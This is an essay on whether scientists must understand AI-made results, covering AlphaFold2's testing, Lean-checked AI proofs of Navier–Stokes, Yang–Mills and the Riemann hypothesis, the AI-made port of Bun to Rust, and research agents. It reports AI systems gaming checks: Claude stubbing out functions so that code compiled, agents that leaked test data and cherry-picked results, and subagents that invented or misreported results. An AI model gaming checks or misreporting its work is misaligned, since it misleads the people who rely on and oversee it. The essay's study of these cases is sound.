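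The tests of AlphaFold2 were unusually good. Since 1994 structural biologists have held a contest every two years called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Its organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found or will soon find, but have not published. Contestants submit predictions without seeing the answers, so they cannot adjust their programs to fit them. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental shapes without knowing who submitted them, which prevents them from favouring a famous laboratory.

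In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, on a scale that measures how many of a protein's amino acids are close to their correct positions. Biologists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. One group of experimenters found that a prediction matched each half of their protein to within about 0.7 ångströms, less than the width of a hydrogen atom. At one point they suspected fraud, because they had sent the coordinates to colleagues over the internet. The organisers reassured them that the same contestant had done as well on other proteins.

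The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who worked on a rival method, agreed in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* and reported that most attendees seemed to agree too. This is strong testimony because AlphaFold2 had made parts of these researchers' own work obsolete.

AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which predicts how well the arrangement of atoms around it would match an experimental structure. DeepMind trained the program to produce this score by comparing its predictions with known structures. Biologists treat scores above 90 as very high confidence. Amina can therefore look up the scores around her pocket, much as she might ask a crystallographer which parts of a structure to doubt.

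### Where the evidence stops

The contest's verdict covered single protein chains, but many proteins work in groups. Even for a single chain, a prediction can be more accurate for the parts than for the whole. The prediction that alarmed the experimenters was nearly perfect for each half of the protein but less accurate about how the halves fit together.

Confidence scores have limits too. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin compared AlphaFold2's scores with the measured quality of its models and reported a gap. In the 2022 contest, models of groups of chains had received different confidence scores despite very similar measured quality. Crystallographers have also found amino acids with scores of 93.9 and 90.5 whose side chains, the parts that stick out from the main chain, pointed the wrong way. Side chains line the pocket that Amina's molecules have to fit, so such an error could ruin her design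 even if the model had the enzyme's overall shape right.

Computer scientists trying to make AlphaFold fail found protein sequences that differed in only five amino acids, out of hundreds or thousands, but for which it predicted very different shapes. Proteins that similar usually fold alike. Such sequences may be rare in nature, but the predictions also suggest that AlphaFold has not simply learned the physics of folding.

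The contest did not test some of the things that matter to Amina. Thomas Terwilliger, whose team compared predictions with experiments, told Berkeley Lab that the predictions do not account for some elements of a protein's environment, and that one sequence can produce more than one crystal structure. An enzyme may also change shape when a drug molecule enters its pocket. His team recommends treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses that experimenters should confirm.

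Users may also apply the confidence score to questions it was not designed for. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have often taken signs of credibility out of context and used them for unsuitable purposes. Lee is writing about AI tools for evaluating research, but Amina would make the same mistake if she read a score of 93 as a 93 per cent chance that a drug would bind.

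Ortmann's condition that reliability be established for the context in question allows for all these limits. But someone has to decide whether Amina's context is close enough to the contest's. That person must know that side chains matter to drugs, that enzymes change shape, and that the contest mostly scored something else. Ortmann's argument therefore still requires someone to understand proteins and the test, but not how AlphaFold2 works inside.

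### Believing a result, catching its errors and explaining it

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that understanding has a single purpose. Amina might need someone to understand the structure so that she can believe it, so that someone will notice if it is wrong, or because science aims to understand things. AlphaFold2's record matters more for some of these purposes than for others.

The record is largely enough to justify believing the structure. If her enzyme works as a single chain and has high scores throughout, Amina has good reason to accept its overall shape. Some philosophers deny that such a belief is knowledge. Zakharova describes a comparison with a lottery, in which someone with one ticket in a million knows the odds but not that her ticket will lose. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) makes a related argument that a doctor who follows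 an opaque but reliable system does not know that the resulting belief is true, because from his point of view it could easily be false this time.

Zakharova nevertheless concludes that AlphaFold2 produces scientific knowledge, even though no person knows the principles it uses. The lottery comparison is also weaker than it looks. Every lottery ticket has the same chance, but the confidence scores vary between proteins and between regions of a protein, so Amina has some evidence about this pocket in particular. Before she orders 40 molecules, she needs to know whether the structure is likely enough to be right to justify the cost, not whether her belief counts as knowledge.

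Catching errors is harder. Koskinen remarks that a scientist would probably notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but could miss a subtler error. The toaster comes from an experiment in which researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. The experiment showed that people can find a weakness in an opaque system by attacking it, even when they cannot fully explain it. But somebody has to think of the right attack, and Rathkopf (2025) notes in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* that generative AI makes errors that look plausible. For example, a misplaced loop in a protein looks much like a correct one.

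How well Amina's laboratory test can expose a bad structure depends on the result. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the pocket is wrong. Designing drugs is hard, so even if the pocket is right, there is a 30 per cent chance that none of the 40 molecules will bind. If the pocket is wrong, that chance is 95 per cent.

| Result of the test | Chance that the pocket is wrong |
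|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% |
| At least one molecule binds | 0.8% |
| No molecule binds | 26% |

A success would strongly support the structure. After a failure, the most likely explanation would still be that the 40 molecules were poor, and Amina might spend another year designing more for a pocket that does not exist. If a colleague had solved the structure, she could ask to see the data for that region. With a prediction, she has the scores and whatever a structural biologist can infer from similar proteins. If these do not settle whether the pocket exists, somebody will have to do the experiment that the prediction was meant to replace.

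This supports part of Heidari and Mohseni's answer to the collider precedent, which is that a human expert's understanding stays in the community, where others can question it. They value understanding partly because it lets a community anticipate, diagnose and correct failures. They add that a system's accuracy so far does not guarantee its accuracy in new domains.

Their contrast between human experts and AI needs a qualification. A crystallographer who had determined the enzyme's shape could not fully explain why it folds that way either, because biologists have no general theory of folding. But she would understand her evidence well enough to explain why the X-ray data supported this shape and where they were weak, and Amina could question her about it. A predicted structure lacks that kind of expert, which matters more for catching errors than whether anyone can explain why the protein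 folds as it does.

Explaining why proteins fold serves the last purpose, satisfying an aim of science. Heidari and Mohseni reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that scientists also value understanding for its own sake. *Starting at Go* compares AlphaFold2 to Kepler's laws. Astronomers could use those laws to predict the orbits of planets accurately, but they could not use the laws' full power until Newton found the mechanics behind them. AlphaFold2 has not yet led biologists to the equivalent of Newton's mechanics.

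Scientists may care less than philosophers do about understanding a part before relying on it. *Scientific slop* describes how researchers worldwide adopted AlphaFold without any ethics panel asking whether people should go on predicting structures themselves, and concludes that they valued the result and not the process. Their behaviour shows that they wanted the structures, but they may also have wanted an explanation, just as astronomers who used Kepler's laws still had a use for Newton's explanation of them. Doctors likewise used X-rays long before physicists could explain them with quantum mechanics.

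Heidari and Mohseni accept this order of events. They would let people use a verified finding before anyone understands it, as long as papers that depend on it say so and researchers give priority to explaining the findings that other work depends on most. Amina could follow that advice by stating in her paper that the pocket comes from a prediction. She should also state that people have tested the program but not this particular output, so her structure does not quite fit their category of verified findings. The aim of understanding is therefore a reason to keep studying how proteins fold and to label predictions honestly, but it does not forbid her to use one.

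### When every part is a new kind of part

AlphaFold2 suits Ortmann's argument well because it is a fixed program that performs one task, and experimenters can find the right answers without it. An AI research agent, by contrast, plans and carries out a series of steps, such as searching the literature, extracting data, writing code and drafting conclusions. According to *Evidence-based AI*, small errors early in such a series can grow into confident but wrong recommendations, and the series can make it hard to see where the uncertainty came in. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 30 steps without an error only about 55 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent.

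Suppose Amina asks an agent whether her enzyme is a good drug target. The agent reads 200 papers, leaves out the measurements it considers unreliable, writes a program to combine the rest and concludes that blocking the enzyme would kill the parasite. The next week, another laboratory uses the same agent to look for side effects in patients' records. No one has a hundred solved examples of either task, so no one can run a contest like CASP to test the agent on them.

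The agent may still have an impressive record, say 950 successes in 1,000 varied tasks. If the failures were scattered at random, the agent would have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing at Amina's task. But all 50 failures may have occurred in tasks where the agent had to notice that two laboratories had measured different things under the same name. If her task is of that kind, the record gives her almost no reason to believe the answer. To find out whether it is, somebody has to examine the task and compare it with the earlier ones, which requires much of the understanding that the record was supposed to replace.

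A confidence score would not solve this by itself. AlphaFold2's scores are useful because biologists have compared them with thousands of experimental structures. An agent can also give its answer a confidence score of 93 per cent, but people can learn how reliable that figure is only by comparing many such scores with correct answers on similar tasks. The developer may then replace the model that runs the agent, in which case those comparisons were made on a different system.

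Peters's conditions also become harder to meet. Developers can monitor and control a protein predictor because they know what it is for and what a good result would be. A developer who does not know what an agent will be asked to do next month cannot have validated it for that task. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* distinguishes AI used as a tool, which people can test and fully control, from AI used as an assistant with some autonomy, and suggests that different notions of trust may apply to each.

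The reliability argument still works for some of what agents do. Testers can give an agent thousands of abstracts that people have already sorted and measure how often it picks the relevant ones, and they can test other routine steps the same way. But deciding which measurements of Amina's enzyme to leave out is not routine, and a high score for sorting abstracts is little evidence that the agent decided well. Before others build on that decision, a person who knows the measurements should be able to explain and defend it. The main exception is a part that anyone can check directly, such as a proof written for a proof assistant.

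## Can a proof checker replace the person who understands the proof?

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson reduced the problem to thousands of possible arrangements of spheres and used computers to rule them out. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who worked on the proof for about four years. They said they were 99 per cent certain that it was correct, but they could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy. The journal nevertheless published Hales's paper in 2005.

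Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to write out the whole proof for proof assistants. He rewrote the argument to suit the software, and about twenty collaborators helped him translate it. They finished in 2014. To accept the proof, readers now had to trust a few definitions and some well-tested software, instead of several gigabytes of programs and data. The software did not replace Hales, who could still explain how the proof worked. In autumn 2026, however, mathematicians began to receive proofs that software had checked but nobody could fully explain.

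### How Lean checks a proof

All the 2026 cases use Lean. Users first write a formal statement of the theorem. They then write a proof, or have an AI system write one, mostly as short commands, such as one to simplify an equation. Lean expands the commands into a chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the theorem only if every step follows from a fixed set of rules. The kernel applies the same rules wherever the steps came from, so it does not matter if the system that produced them is faulty or opaque.

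Koskinen's worry about opaque systems is therefore much less serious here. Mathematicians don't have to trust the AI system that found the proof, because they rely on the kernel, whose programmers understand it and can answer for its faults. Mathematicians are also better placed than a chemist using AlphaFold2, because they can check the individual proof, while the chemist relies on the program's record on other proteins.

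But Lean may accept a file that does not prove what its author claims, for any of these reasons:

- The proof may be unfinished. Lean lets a writer type "sorry" in place of a missing step, and then treats the step as proved and issues a warning.
- The writer may have added an assumption. Lean's users can declare new axioms, including the very theorem they are supposed to prove. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones.
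- The kernel may have a bug that lets a false proof through. Lean's developers published an account of one such bug in August 2026. Users can guard against this by exporting the chain of steps and running it through other checkers, which different people have written in different programming languages.
- The formal statement may not mean what people think it means.

Software can do most of the checking needed to rule out the first three. But somebody has to run it, and AI systems sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, AI-generated Lean code can provide important evidence for a theorem, but only after people have run certain tests on it.

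Checking the statement takes a reader who knows the subject. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as "for every even number *n* greater than 2, there are primes *p* and *q* such that *n* − *p* − *q* = 0." In ordinary arithmetic this is the conjecture. But when Lean works with the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero, so 10 − 7 − 11 = 0. Any two large enough primes satisfy the equation, and a beginner could prove the statement in a few lines. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and so would every other checker, because they would all check it against the same statement.

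A person therefore has to vouch for the formal statement and every definition it uses. Stating Goldbach's conjecture takes only whole numbers and primes, but a theorem in physics may depend on hundreds of lines of definitions. A mistake in any of them could make the theorem easier to prove or change its meaning.

### Navier–Stokes and its two proofs

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time, and the proof showed that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and produced a 166-page manuscript and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* specifies that they resolved a forced version of the problem, in which something outside the fluid pushes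 on it.

OpenAI described the Lean files as formalisations of the results in the manuscript. Lean had not checked the manuscript's argument, although a reader could reasonably have taken the description to mean that it had. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) and found that some steps have different proofs.

They first show with a small example how this can happen. The claim is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately bad proof that factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and treats both factors as nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof. It instead produced a correct proof using the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it, even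 though the argument ChatGPT was supposed to translate was wrong.

An AI system that translates proofs in this way typically writes a version, runs it through Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean's kernel checks whether the formal proof establishes the formal statement, but it has no access to the written argument, so it cannot check whether the formal proof follows that argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system can produce a proof that Lean accepts only by departing from the argument.

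The clearest difference between OpenAI's manuscript and the Lean proof is in Lemma 8.6. Given a function *F* on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined), the lemma recovers another function whose rate of change in a certain slanting direction is *F*. To limit how wildly the recovered function varies, the lemma bounds its first *m* derivatives in terms of the derivatives of *F*. The manuscript states that *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are enough, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5.

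One can see where these numbers come from by writing *F* as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency *k*, which is a pair of whole numbers, and |*k*| is the size of that frequency. Recovering the function can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by up to |*k*|*ᵐ*. But if *F* has *m* + *s* bounded derivatives, each wave starts out no larger than about 1/|*k*|*ᵐ*⁺*ˢ*. Multiplying these together gives a bound of about 1/|*k*|*ˢ*⁻¹ for each wave. To control the recovered function, these bounds must have a finite sum. The number of frequencies of a given size grows in proportion to that size, so *s* − 1 must be greater than 2.

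| Extra derivatives of *F* | Bound for each wave | Total over all waves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/\|*k*\|² | Infinite |
| 4 (manuscript) | 1/\|*k*\|³ | Finite |
| 5 (Lean) | 1/\|*k*\|⁴ | Finite |

By this calculation both versions of the lemma are true, and the manuscript's version is stronger because it assumes less about *F*. The Lean proof needed only the weaker version, so the difference seems harmless to the theorem. But mathematicians often use a lemma from a paper without using its main theorem. Anyone who cited the four-derivative bound because "the paper has been checked in Lean" would be relying on a bound that Lean had not checked.

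The second difference is more fundamental, because it concerns how the result is proved. To prove that two solutions of a constructed problem have the same velocity, the manuscript has to bound a term involving pressure. Its bound uses a single measure of how far apart the solutions are, and the argument cites a published theorem. The Lean proof avoids that theorem, and its bound also depends on a second measure. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the manuscript's bound cannot be derived from the Lean bound using the manuscript's own inequality between the two measures. A mistake in this part of the manuscript's argument would not have affected the Lean proof.

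They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the manuscript contains a mistake, but they conclude that the manuscript needs the same refereeing as any other paper. This matters most to people who want to understand why the theorem is true, because they will read the manuscript and not the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

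Bastounis and colleagues also make a more general argument about translation. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation has a solution for every number, neither *n* nor *r* exists, and the remark refers to nothing. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that used it would set *r* to 1, and Lean would accept it. A faithful translator would have to know whether *n* exists. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can work this out for every such equation, even with the help of a machine that solved the halting problem (determining whether any given program will ever stop).

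This result rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but people can still check one particular translation, and most theorems have no unsolvable problem hidden in their definitions. The paper's practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, who examined these formalisations, could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI systems.

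### The October papers

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company published Lean code covering the main result of about 42 per cent of the manuscripts and promised to add more. Xena gives a figure of about 45 per cent, but this includes any paper with some Lean code, even if the code covers only part of the paper.

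By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 400 such papers, but the true error rate may be higher, since this figure includes only errors that someone has found and acted on. The papers with Lean code could also be wrong, because, according to Xena, nobody had yet systematically run the tests that would show what the code proved.

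It is unclear who vouches for what in most of these papers. OpenAI released them as new results, but an organisation that publishes 722 papers at once cannot vouch for each one as an author does. Before using a result, a reader has to find out whether the paper has Lean code, whether the code covers that result, and whether anyone has compared the formal statement with the claim. If the paper has no code, the reader needs a referee to check the proof.

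### Yang–Mills and the theorem that was too weak

Checking the statement became the main job with the next result. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. But mathematicians lacked a proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions. The official version of the problem, which Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, requires such a proof and a second result, the mass gap, which would rule out massless particles.

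OpenAI announced on 26 October that it had a proof of existence. According to the company's account, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models produced a written proof on 9 September. The company held it back because it was so long and complex, and waited until the models had finished the Lean version on 16 October. OpenAI thus made the Lean version a condition for announcing a proof that would have taken people far longer than five weeks to read.

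It gave the material to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross and including Jaffe. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean version matched those physicists and mathematicians normally use, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written one. A week later they said they were satisfied and released the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

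The committee therefore vouched for the theorem's statement and relied on the kernel to check the proof. The committee's announcement of 25 November showed why vouching for the theorem's statement required experts. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, Douglas and colleagues wrote. They had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. A theorem stating only that some quantum theory in four dimensions satisfies the usual axioms, for example, would be too weak, because a theory of particles that never interact also satisfies them, and physicists have known how to construct one for decades. The kernel would accept a proof about either theory, so noticing the difference requires someone who knows what a Yang–Mills theory is supposed to do.

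Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and writes a blog about physics, thinks the announcement still claimed too much. He argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem explicitly excludes what it calls weak existence. Roughly, a mathematician can approximate a theory on finer and finer grids and show that some sequence of approximations has a limit, without learning much about the limit. This counts only if other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. According to Woit, OpenAI has proved weak existence and nothing comparable to the mass gap, so presenting the result as part of the prize problem was misleading.

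The committee and Woit could both be right. The committee says the formal theorem is about Yang–Mills theory, while Woit says it is not the theorem the prize requires. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which it could be without meeting the prize's terms. The disagreement is about what the million lines of code prove and how OpenAI described the result, not about whether the code contains a mistake. People have to settle it by reading the formal theorem beside the official problem.

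In a comment under a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit also accepted that if an AI-generated mathematics paper has a Lean proof of something new and important, readers know it contains something worthwhile. He complained that OpenAI's broader claims about physics came with no such assurance. OpenAI had said, for example, that its work included a unified completion of the Standard Model, the theory that covers all the known particles. Woit replied that OpenAI's construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. Lean cannot check the claim of a "completion of the Standard Model" because it is a description in English.

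### The Riemann hypothesis

The statement was far easier to check in the next case, although the proof was much longer. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly one half, apart from some well-understood ones called trivial zeros. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out.

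Alpöge posted a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean code. He released no written proof, because he thought a full one would be unreadable. Hindustan Times reports that he could describe the strategy. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

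IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He took his account of Claude's parts of the argument from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He said anyone in doubt should consult the Lean code.

Within a day, two organisations had done so. The Lean Focused Research Organization promotes the development and use of Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative supports Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In a joint announcement that appears in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They used Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, two of which, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they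 cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert export, a plain record of the steps, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the result.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a similar check by a reviewer named Sutherland, who compiled all 175,187 files without an error. A checker called nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche took a little over three. Another, lean4lean, reached a computing limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A person reading one line of the code every second, day and night, would need about 200 days to finish it and would probably still not understand it.

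The formal statement, on the other hand, fits on a few lines. Mathlib's contributors had written it before Alpöge began, so neither he nor Claude could have made it easier to suit their proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor the number 1, then the real part of *s* is one half. The usual wording does not mention 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one. The exception keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis. Many mathematicians can explain this and defend it against questions, which is the kind of understanding the rule requires.

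Sutherland also tested the formal statement by using the proof to derive other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the statement had been weaker than the hypothesis, this would probably have failed at some point. The test was valuable because it went beyond rereading the few lines of the statement itself.

The case for believing this result is therefore very strong, probably stronger than it was in 1981 for the classification of the finite simple groups, which had a gap that nobody could have found by running a program. Alpöge's proof has no missing steps, and the people who certified it can explain the statement and the method of checking. But nobody can yet give more than an outline of why the hypothesis is true.

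Whether this breaks the rule depends on what counts as a part, as it did with the four-colour theorem. If we treat the 17 million lines as one long calculation, every part has someone who understands it, because people understand why the kernel's acceptance makes the result correct. But each lemma in Alpöge's proof is also a part. If a colleague asks why one of them holds, the only answer may be that the kernel accepted it. That is a good reason to believe the lemma, but it does not explain why the lemma holds, so the rule as stated is broken.

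### Using a theorem that nobody can explain

Number theorists used the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it. They often prove that a result holds if the hypothesis is true or, more commonly, if a generalised version for a wider family of functions is true. Alpöge says his method proves the generalised version too. If he is right, all these results become unconditional at once, and the people who proved them don't need to know how his proof works.

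A test for prime numbers that goes back to Gary Miller in 1976 shows how direct the benefit can be. To test a number *n*, a program does a simple calculation with every whole number up to 2(ln *n*)². If *n* has 100 digits, that is about 106,000 calculations, which a computer finishes quickly. If *n* passes them all, it is prime, provided the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. A programmer who relies on this test needs the hypothesis to be true but has little reason to care why.

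Somebody still has to make sure that the proof checker verified the right theorem. The joint statement from the two Lean organisations certifies the Riemann hypothesis but does not mention the generalised version, which Miller's test needs. Sutherland's check included statements related to the generalised version. Before relying on them, a number theorist should confirm that they cover the functions in Miller's argument. This is a small job for an expert, but easy to overlook when the headline is that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

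Mistakes of this kind could spread as people build on one another's Lean files. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a single mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything that rests on it. The later theorems would still follow formally, but they might not mean what their users thought. The quasithin gap carried a similar risk, but a group theorist looking for it would have found a missing proof. A mistranslated definition leaves no such gap, because the proofs that use it are complete and pass every check.

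Mathematicians also want more from a theorem than a checker can provide. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, initiated a declaration about AI. Bastounis and colleagues quote its argument that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They add that people care about the Riemann hypothesis partly because the ideas in a proof might solve other problems. Until somebody understands Alpöge's proof, few people can use its ideas to solve other problems.

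People had made little progress on this work by late November. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians had been trying to follow the Navier–Stokes proof since its release, and many who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October criticised AI laboratories for producing almost impenetrable papers. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI. The Yang–Mills committee also plans meetings, and on 25 November it released the rest of OpenAI's material, including the 1,147-page manuscript, with each item marked as unassessed. Other groups had not waited for the manuscript. Woit reports that within hours of the Lean code's release, they were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it. Such explanations may help, but they are translations from code to prose, and someone has to check that they match the code. Alpöge says that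 he intends to understand his proof and write it up properly.

The Lean files may make this easier than an ordinary proof of the same length would. A mathematician who wants to know whether a lemma needs a certain assumption can delete the assumption, run the check again and see which steps fail. This partly tests whether someone can say when the lemma would fail, which is part of understanding it. But a failed check shows only that this proof needed the assumption. The lemma might still be true without it, and settling that would take another proof or a counterexample.

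## What stands behind AI-made code and data analysis that no proof checker can certify?

Lean can check every step of a proof, but no program can check in the same way whether a chemist chose suitable controls or a statistician removed the right outliers. Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that fields without proofs need another way to verify what AI agents produce. Researchers rely on test suites, held-out data, simulated signals and replication. Part of a result can pass any of these checks even if no one can explain why it is right.

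### Checking against known answers

Suppose an AI agent writes a program to find a rare kind of decay in the data from Lena's lead-glass detector. Lena could start with a test suite, a collection of inputs with known correct outputs. She runs the program on a hundred events that physicists have already classified and checks whether its results match theirs. She still won't know how the program handles kinds of events that nobody thought to include.

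She could also hold back a tenth of the data while the agent develops the program, then test the finished program on it. This would expose a program that had merely adapted to quirks of the data it was built on. But the held-out events come from the same months as the rest, so a good score does not show that the program will still work once radiation has darkened the glass.

Lena can also plant simulated decays in the data. If she plants 1,000 and the program finds 800, she can infer that the 240 real decays it finds represent about 300. But suppose a fault in the detector hides a quarter of the real decays, and the simulation omits the fault. The program then finds only 600 of every 1,000 real decays, and the true number is 400. Planting more simulated decays would keep giving the wrong figure of 80 per cent.

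Finally, another group could repeat the work. This is a stronger test if they build their own program and simulation, because they may not make the same mistake. Rerunning the agent's program on the same data only checks whether it gives the same answer again.

These checks also depend on the agent not having seen the answers or cherry-picked results. Mo reports that Ziming Luo and colleagues examined two open-source "AI Scientist" systems and found that test data had leaked into training and that the systems had selected results after the fact. Readers could easily miss such faults in the finished papers. Luo's team needed the code and the logs of the whole process to detect them.

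### A million lines of Rust

Programmers have unusually thorough tests, and Sumner (2026) relied on them for a very large piece of AI-made work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how he used Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He had originally written Bun in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need a year to translate the 535,496 lines of Zig. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, it took 11 days in May 2026 and about $165,000 worth of computing. Sumner works for Anthropic, which also owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

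Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed lines, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On Linux there were more than 60,000, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner accepted the new code into Bun's main version once every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

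He did not read all of the just over a million lines the change added, which were far more than one person could study in 11 days. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read those rules, monitored the workflows and checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies. He also read "a lot of the code" beside the original. This supervision mattered because, for example, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change the instructions.

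Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code, because the translation is so close. If so, the engineers who could explain the old parts can explain the new ones, and the rule largely holds. But Sumner also lists 19 known regressions (things the translation broke), all of which his team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

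One involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition is false. In Zig, Bun's assertion was an ordinary function, so the code inside its brackets always ran. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from released programs, along with everything inside it. This one contained a step that Bun needed to reload a web page after a developer edits it, so the step ran in the debug version, which programmers use to look for faults, but not in the version users received. An engineer who knew the Zig line well could easily have approved the Rust line because it looked familiar.

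In another case, Claude left a value of 64, marked as temporary in a comment beside it, where the Zig code used a much larger number. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. A person who read the line could have caught the problem, but evidently no test used enough file names to reveal it.

The port nevertheless seems to have worked well. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used it since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. But Sumner could check the new program against the old one, which already gave the right answer for most inputs. Researchers usually have no such program to compare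 against.

### Working experiments, rejected papers

An agent doing original research has no old version to match. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model usage and further credit for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

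The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote scripts to reproduce their results. Subagents, which did smaller tasks, invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught each case. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better.

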